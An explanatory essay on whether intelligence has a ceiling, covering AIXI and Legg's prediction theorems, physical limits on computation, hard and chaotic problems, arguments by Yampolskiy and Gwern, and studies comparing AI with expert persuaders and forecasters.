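AIXI makes predictions using Solomonoff induction. This method considers every possible program, discards those whose output doesn't match the data, and combines the predictions of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. In theory, it eventually makes the right predictions for every pattern a computer could produce. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that such universal reliability is not so hard to achieve in theory. But the method isn't computable, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable method can do the same.

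His proof shows that for any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can generate a sequence that the first gets wrong every time. The second program runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction.

For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always predicts that the last symbol will repeat. The second program outputs 1. The predictor now guesses 1, so the second program outputs 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern. A programmer could make the predictor recognise alternation, but the same trick would then produce a different sequence that defeated the new version. Random guessing doesn't help, because the second program can output whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor will do no better than chance.

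The second program is only slightly longer than the first, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly *n* bits or more. Legg also proved that such a predictor exists for every *n* and needs to be only slightly more complex than *n* bits. So for any predictor, there is another that can learn every sequence up to a higher level of complexity.

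Legg extends the result to agents that act, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. He also finds that beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits, for reasonable choices of reference machine, mathematicians can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such programs exist. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Developers have made progress with neural networks largely through experiment, though his theorem doesn't show that neural networks are the best approach.

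The proof allows a predictor unlimited time and data, so the result is less relevant to practical problems than it may seem. Legg describes one simple predictor that eventually learns any sequence whose *n*th symbol a computer can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That limit is about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth symbol, so any sequence the predictor fails to learn is one that no real computer could produce for long.

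However, that predictor would be too slow to be useful. A faster one can fail on a sequence that takes little computation to produce, because another program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. Similarly, someone with a copy of a rock-paper-scissors program that never chose at random could use the copy to work out each move in advance and win every round.

### Endless improvement below a fixed top

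AIXI has the highest possible score but isn't computable. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to that score but never reach it. So there is no best computable agent, and scores can keep rising forever. If an agent scores 0.1 below AIXI, though, all later improvements can add at most 0.1 in total.

The proof uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. An agent can store AIXI's first *k* moves in a table, follow them, and then make any moves at all. If each round counts half as much as the one before, an agent that copies the first ten moves loses at most 1/1,024 of the maximum reward.

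The table must list the right move for every situation the agent might meet. If the environment can respond in four ways each round, a table for ten moves needs about 350,000 entries, and a table for twenty needs about 370 billion. The proof shows that better agents exist, but it doesn't provide a way to fill in the entries.

Researchers have found programs that approach AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing time. According to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute to make equal gains in intelligence. Progress would also be hard to measure. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true score gradually, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

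### A hierarchy with no top

Some theorists rank intelligence by which problems a system can solve at all, instead of by an average score. Some unsolvable problems are harder than others. No program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. A machine that could answer every question of that kind still couldn't always tell whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs. A machine that could answer those questions too would face harder ones, and the hierarchy continues without end.

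Cognitive systems could form a similar hierarchy if they aren't limited to a fixed program. For example, people keep changing the hardware and software of a real computer network, and no program written in advance determines all of those changes. In a mathematical model of such systems, some systems can do things that an ordinary computer can't, and every level has a higher one above it, so intelligence has no maximum on this ranking.

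The same model supports an argument against superintelligence. In this argument, human-level intelligence is no higher than the second level of unsolvable problems, and a superintelligence must be above human level. Some problems on the second level need resources that grow faster than any program could calculate, so even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to reach superintelligence.

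This is a much stricter requirement than any company has set. A program that made a century of medical discoveries in a week would not qualify if an ordinary computer could run it. The argument also ranks people very high without showing that they can solve such problems, and nobody has a method for determining whether any given program will stop.

### The best program for a fixed budget

Real computers have limited memory and time, which gives a much simpler argument for a maximum. In *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, a transcript of a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that there are only finitely many ways to choose 10⁴⁰ operations. At least one of those choices must be the best, whatever definition of "best" is used.

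The same is true of program length. There are 14 strings of one to three bits, so someone could test them all and pick the best. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 80 trillion years to get through them. A best program exists for every budget, but with a budget of 100 bits nobody could find it by checking every candidate, and a larger budget might allow a better one.

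Christiano, who said he was speculating, also thought that for any goal there is an ideal way to behave. Working out that behaviour would probably require a system to simulate every universe it might be in. He expected this to be exponentially slow or worse, so nothing in the physical universe could do it.

### What remains of the claim

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a highest possible score whichever reference machine it uses, so the claim that intelligence has "no mathematical ceiling" is false if it means that every formal measure is unlimited. The choice of machine affects the top score and which agent gets it, but that score is always below 1. Rescaling the scores could remove the upper limit, but it wouldn't make any agent more capable.

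A weaker version of the claim is true. If there is no limit on a program's length or running time, for every program there is another that scores higher. This follows from Leike and Hutter's proof, and Legg's theorem supports a similar claim about learning.

That version is of little use to someone building a machine. The next improvement might be as small as one part in 10³⁰, or need more memory than anyone could manufacture. If memory and time are limited, there is again a best program, and physics determines how much memory and time a machine could have.

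Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff induction, and that adding planning would bring it closer to AIXI. They see this as a reason to think current methods could achieve a great deal, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

The existence of a top score doesn't show how far above people it is. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would rank on their scale. They thought a person would do well in extremely simple environments, but the human brain is quite specialised for information from the human senses, and they considered it possible that people would score not much higher than some existing learning programs.

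## Physical and computational limits on any mind

A machine's memory and speed depend on the energy, matter and space available to it. Physicists have found several limits that apply to anything that processes information, including brains, computer chips and devices nobody has invented yet. These limits don't apply to AIXI because it exists only in theory.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A computer that erases a bit of information must give off some heat. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, gives the minimum as

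E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 K, the energy required is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 3.1 K it would be 100 times lower, but keeping a computer that cold on Earth takes energy.

Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* where the heat comes from. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so information can't vanish. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the record of what the cell held before has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, the result is heat.

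Only operations that lose information have to use up energy. Changing 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 loses nothing, because the output determines the input. The operation AND, which gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, does lose information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that lose nothing, so in principle thinking doesn't have to use up any energy. In practice every computer makes errors and has to erase them, so Lloyd expects any real machine to give off heat.

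### Energy and the speed of thought

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. To flip a bit, a physical system has to change from one state to another that is completely distinguishable from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. Earlier limits used the spread of the energy instead of the average. A system with little energy on average can still have an enormous spread, so those limits did not rule out unlimited speed.

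A system with energy E that switches between two states can make at most 4E/h changes a second. One that passes through a long sequence of different states can make at most half as many, so an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only a highly constrained class of quantum states can reach the limit exactly.

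Lloyd applied the faster rate to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one runs more slowly, so the limit is the same for one very fast mind as for a million slower ones sharing that energy.

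Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop, because it would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

Lloyd also estimated how fast a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute. If most of its roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei each stored a bit, and each bit could change 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This is a better guide to what engineers might one day approach, but it is still an upper limit, and Lloyd doesn't provide a design for a computer that would reach it.

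### How much a mind can store

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in 1981. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives it as

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

S is the entropy of a system, which depends on how many states the system could be in. R is the radius of a sphere that can enclose it, E is its total energy, including the energy of its mass, ħ is h divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it to bits. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

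Bekenstein explains in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the bound came from thought experiments with black holes. Suppose someone drops an object into a black hole while adding as little energy as possible. The object's entropy disappears from the outside, and the black hole's entropy grows by an amount that depends on the energy it absorbs. If a small object with little energy could have unlimited entropy, total entropy would fall, which would violate an extended version of the second law of thermodynamics.

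The bound is still a conjecture. According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), whether it holds depends on which systems count and how one defines their entropy, energy and radius. For example, if nature had an enormous number of kinds of field with identical properties, a system could have enough states at a given energy to exceed the bound.

The exact status of the bound hardly matters to an engineer. Bekenstein (2014) says in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems* that it is too loose to usefully limit even a state-of-the-art computer memory. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, is some 75 billion times lower than the bound.

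The time it takes to read a memory can limit a mind long before the memory's size does. Reading 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take more than 3,000 years, so a mind with that much memory would have to read many parts of it at once.

### Why larger minds are slower to coordinate

No signal can travel faster than light, so a message needs at least 2R/c seconds to cross a machine of radius R.

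| Width of the machine | Minimum time for a signal to cross |
|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 0.3 billionths of a second |
| The Earth | 0.04 seconds |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes |
| The Milky Way | About 100,000 years |

Brains are far from this limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does.

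According to If Anyone Builds It, physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions of times faster. But a faster mind has to be smaller if its parts are to exchange the same number of messages per step of thought. At 10,000 times human speed, the machine could be up to 45 metres wide. At a million times it could be up to 45 centimetres wide, and at a billion times, less than half a millimetre. This isn't a strict limit, because a larger machine could think that fast if its parts rarely needed to communicate.

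Signal delay would limit even the ultimate laptop. Each of its bits could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so most of its work would have to happen in parallel. Compressing the laptop would shorten the delay but reduce its memory. If it were compressed into a one-kilogram black hole, it would store only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

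A mind the size of a galaxy could know far more than a small one, but sending a question across it and getting an answer back would take 200,000 years. Its regions would have to make most decisions on their own, so the mind would behave more like a collection of civilisations than one person.

### Comparing the brain with the Landauer limit

At 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second.

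*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computation would be enough to match the brain, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and Carlsmith thinks each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

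Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at less than 10%. He stresses that the science is far from settled. Some detailed models of single neurons suggest much higher figures, while noise and redundancy in the brain suggest lower ones.

The Landauer figure is 70,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but the first counts bit erasures and the second counts operations. A FLOP on a standard chip consists of many small steps, most of which lose information. Carlsmith calculates that with current multiplier circuit designs, 20 watts could power only about 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, even if the circuits wasted no energy beyond the Landauer minimum. A computer that used reversible steps could do far more, because it would erase very few bits.

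The brain also doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the same job, but that doesn't reveal how many bricks are in the steel one. For these reasons, he doesn't treat the Landauer figure as a firm upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain, although he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher.

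The comparison suggests that physics allows much more computation than the brain performs. If 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, an ideal 20-watt machine with today's circuit designs could do 10,000 times as much calculation, though it wouldn't necessarily be 10,000 times as intelligent.

Existing computers are much less energy-efficient than the brain. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but it used about 30 megawatts. On his central estimate, the brain does several thousand times as much useful calculation per joule as Fugaku. Raw speed isn't enough to match the brain. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith warns that processors sit idle if memory can't supply data fast enough, and that the right software may be very hard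 to create.

Heat would also be a serious problem for a mind a billion times faster than a person. Such a mind would need about 10²⁴ operations a second on Carlsmith's central estimate. If each operation erased just one bit at body temperature, the machine would give off about 3,000 watts, as much as an electric kettle, from a space less than half a millimetre wide.

### Problems that grow faster than hardware

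The work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that even a huge increase in computing power makes little difference. Suppose a safe has a row of on/off switches. Only one combination opens it, and a wrong combination gives no clue about the right one. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ combinations, so every extra switch doubles the work. The table is based on the generous assumption that a computer can try one combination with each operation.

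| Computer | Combinations a second | Switches it can handle in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A fast processor | 10⁹ | 54 |
| One a million times faster | 10¹⁵ | 74 |
| Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 157 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 193 |

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same physical limits to all the matter in the universe. A rough version of the calculation starts with the observable universe's ordinary matter, about 10⁵³ kilograms. If all of it had worked at the ultimate laptop's speed since the Big Bang, it could have tried every combination on a safe with about 400 switches. The best possible quantum search needs only about the square root of the number of tries, so it could handle twice as many switches, but the tries needed would still grow exponentially with each added switch.

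Intelligence doesn't help with this safe because there is nothing to work out. Most practical problems have more structure. A courier who has to visit 20 towns and return home can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would take two years. With 25 towns it would take almost ten million years. But the courier can ignore most routes, such as those that keep crossing the country and coming back.

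Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest route through a set of cities quickly. This problem is "NP-hard", and a fast general method for any NP-hard problem would quickly solve a very large class of problems whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Other problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. One example is Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Anyone who could always tell whether programs stop would know whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to find out since 1742. But undecidability only rules out a method that works for every program, so a mathematician,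 human or artificial, might still settle this case.

### Why some forecasts need impossible measurements

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they change the whole outcome. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the temperature is wrong by about 3 degrees. If the initial measurements are accurate to 0.1 degrees, the forecast lasts five days. A 15-day forecast would need measurements everywhere in the atmosphere to be accurate to about 0.0001 degrees, and a 25-day forecast would need accuracy to a ten-millionth of a degree.

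A more intelligent system could build a better weather model or find better places to put the instruments, but it couldn't recover information that nobody had measured. The real atmosphere may be even less predictable than this example, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that, for this reason, it might be impossible to forecast particular weather more than a few weeks ahead, however accurate the measurements.

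An agent doesn't always need a long forecast, though. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but a person can keep it upright with frequent small corrections, each of which needs a forecast of only a fraction of a second.

### Yampolskiy's case for an upper limit

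Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, concludes that the amount of matter in the universe sets a definite upper limit on achievable intelligence, because more complex systems need more parts and therefore more matter. This is a good argument against unlimited intelligence in a universe with finite resources. It doesn't establish where the limit is, and Yampolskiy accepts that current computers are obviously far from it.

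He also argues that software may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. If P ≠ NP, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, and he thinks any improvements to these will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. That last claim seems too strong. Researchers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 towns, which no amount of hardware could have done by checking every route. They did it by finding better methods, which is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

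He also argues that a program can't make itself more capable at all. If it rewrote itself and then solved a problem it previously couldn't, the rewriting would count as part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along. This argument depends on two meanings of "could", being able to do something now and being able to learn to do it. Someone who can't speak Finnish could take lessons, but it is still useful to distinguish them from someone who already speaks it. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero, a self-taught version of AlphaGo, could play superhuman Go only after about five million practice games.

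Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Matt Mahoney about programs that repeatedly rewrite themselves without outside information. To describe the millionth version, someone needs only the original program and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. The millionth version is therefore hardly more complex than the first, and Mahoney infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge. But it can take an enormous amount of work to work out what a short description implies. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people spent thousands of years learning to play it well. Real AI systems can also gain outside information from experiments and people's work.

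Yampolskiy also discusses whether a program can recognise an improvement. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result, implies that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. Developers can avoid part of this problem by designing programs whose behaviour they can analyse. They can also test a program on many tasks without proving how it will do on all of them. Yampolskiy leaves open the possibility that intelligence has no upper bound.

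### Gwern's reply

The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hard problems need not prevent AI from gaining large advantages over people. He is responding to the argument that most important problems are exponentially hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. On that view, the agent gains only slightly greater rewards, which have little effect in the long run.

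Gwern disputes every step of this argument. Results showing that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, whereas people often need only a good answer in a typical case. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes on the floor.

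Small advantages can matter a great deal when agents compete. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating that implied a 94% expected score against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If draws were impossible, the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A delivery company that cut its costs by 1 or 2% would gain a major advantage because profits in the industry are only a few per cent of revenue.

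Gwern also discusses an argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam that AI progress will level off. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a new one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are, which is about 70% of its own level. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself instead, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent as the original. He adds that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power. If each improvement takes more computing power than the last, progress levels off when the supply is fixed, but it can continue as long as the supply grows fast enough.

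Diminishing returns can also add up to large effects. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Even if each additional neuron contributed less than the one before, the total difference was enough for people to build cities and travel to the Moon. Gwern accepts that physics probably rules out infinite intelligence and says the theory of hard problems shows at most that neither people nor AI can be omnipotent.

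His examples work best when a problem has shortcuts, and good encryption is designed to have none. Trying every possible 256-bit key would take Lloyd's ultimate laptop about seven billion billion years, and an approximately correct key is useless. But intelligence agencies have read encrypted messages by stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post and exploiting mistakes in software. A more intelligent attacker could be much better at finding such workarounds, even if it is no better at guessing the key.

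## Tasks on which more intelligence stops helping

Physics allows minds far more capable than people's, but on some tasks the extra ability would make no difference. The ceiling on a task is easiest to find in games, because the rules fix the best possible result. It is much harder to find for curing diseases or changing someone's mind, and people disagree about how close the best humans already are to it.

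### Perfect play and draws

Like noughts and crosses, draughts ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A team at the University of Alberta proved this in 2007, after 18 years of computer calculation.

Nobody has solved chess, but perfect play probably leads to a draw there too. As chess engines have improved, a larger share of the games between them has ended in draws, and organisers of engine tournaments now start many games from unequal positions so that fewer are drawn. In a match that DeepMind reported in 2018, its self-taught program AlphaZero won 155 games against the engine Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaZero won 96% of the games that had a winner, but it scored 57% overall because a draw counts as half a win. If perfect play does lead to a draw and both programs had played perfectly, they would have drawn all 1,000 games, and the result could not have shown which program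 was more capable.

People play chess well below this ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses handicaps to estimate the gap. When engines first overtook the human champion, they could not start a pawn down and still win. Today they can start about 2.4 pawns down and win, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect. Two engines can therefore both level off near a ceiling that no person has approached.

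### Why no forecaster can beat chance

Chance limits how accurate forecasts can be. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%. A forecaster who says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and every other forecast has a higher, and therefore worse, expected score.

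| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is noise, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which a superintelligence could at best reduce to zero. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so it takes many questions to tell an excellent forecaster from a perfect one.

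For most events, though, the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a new poll could sort these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. The best expected score would fall from 0.21 to about 0.15. A more intelligent forecaster might think of running that poll, or notice that someone had already run it. But some uncertainty would remain, partly because chaotic systems magnify differences too small to measure.

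The amount of noise also depends on the subject. Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of forecasting methods, thinks that good forecasters may already be close to the limit. The study found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had errors only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports and 6% smaller for cinema takings. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always guessing 50% would give. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a website where most questions are about geopolitics, beat the same baseline by 0.13.

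### Marginal returns to intelligence

An air force with more pilots than planes gains little from hiring another pilot, so economists would say the marginal return to pilots is low. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies this idea to intelligence and asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

A laboratory might test 100 drug candidates a year, of which 2 work. A more intelligent chemist might choose better candidates and raise the number that work to 20. A perfect chemist would reach 100, and after that more intelligence would add nothing unless it helped the laboratory run more tests.

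Amodei lists five things that could hold back results when intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
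- Laws, institutions and habits change slowly. An AI system that respected the rules on clinical trials would have to wait for the trials.
- The laws of physics set limits that nothing can get around.

All of these limits except the last may weaken with time. A superintelligence could not produce accelerator data that doesn't exist, but it might help people build a bigger accelerator sooner. It might also find a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals. Amodei expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to find ways around more and more of them over time.

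He thinks more intelligence would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He also points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.

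The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is informal. Hindsight makes a discovery look easier than it was, and scientists who succeed repeatedly may also have better laboratories and more funding than their colleagues.

Amodei's list covers limits on what intelligence can achieve, and includes no reason for intelligence itself to stop growing. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* complains that he seems to assume, without arguing for it, that AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects this to matter less than people might imagine, because other factors would limit what the better AI could do.

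### The claim that people are already near the ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they think this will seldom leave people far behind. They argue that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI's help. Human limits, especially in speed, explain why machines beat people so easily at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess in this way.

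They suggest that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

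Narayanan gave two reasons for the broader view in an interview with the EFF, a digital rights organisation. He said doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered, so faster thinking alone would not make them much better. He also said that people in other fields have already reached the highest possible performance. For example, he doubts that any "magic piece of text" could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

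The medical example shows a weakness in this argument. If missing knowledge limits doctors, an AI system could raise that limit by doing medical research, as Amodei expects. Persuasion and forecasting are better tests, because researchers can compare AI and people under the same conditions.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

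The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any human group did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
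| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. In an analysis that compared each group with the AI in its own experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters' own performance improved too little to rule out chance.

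The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

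In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The ceiling on lasting persuasion may therefore be much lower than the immediate results suggest, at least for a single conversation.

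The study is strong evidence that these experts were not at the ceiling for persuasion by text message. It does not directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by changing an opinion. The donations did cost them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20, because people often give to charity willingly. They also compared AI with people who have automated tools, whereas the experiments blocked copy and paste to keep AI-written text out of the human messages.

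The tie at human speed fits their idea that speed is people's main weakness. But they also thought speed was irrelevant to most tasks, and it mattered a great deal in this one. The experiments involved only text conversations between strangers, and people may do better in person or with someone who already knows and trusts them.

### Forecasting tournaments

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who predicted things like the price of oil over about four months. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551.

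The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a four-month contest can't test forecasts of events years away. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls such tournaments "exhibition results", although he thinks AI is now close to human performance.

Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten leading bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

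| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to show that the professionals were really better. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

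ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar pattern. In March 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, still led in every category. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

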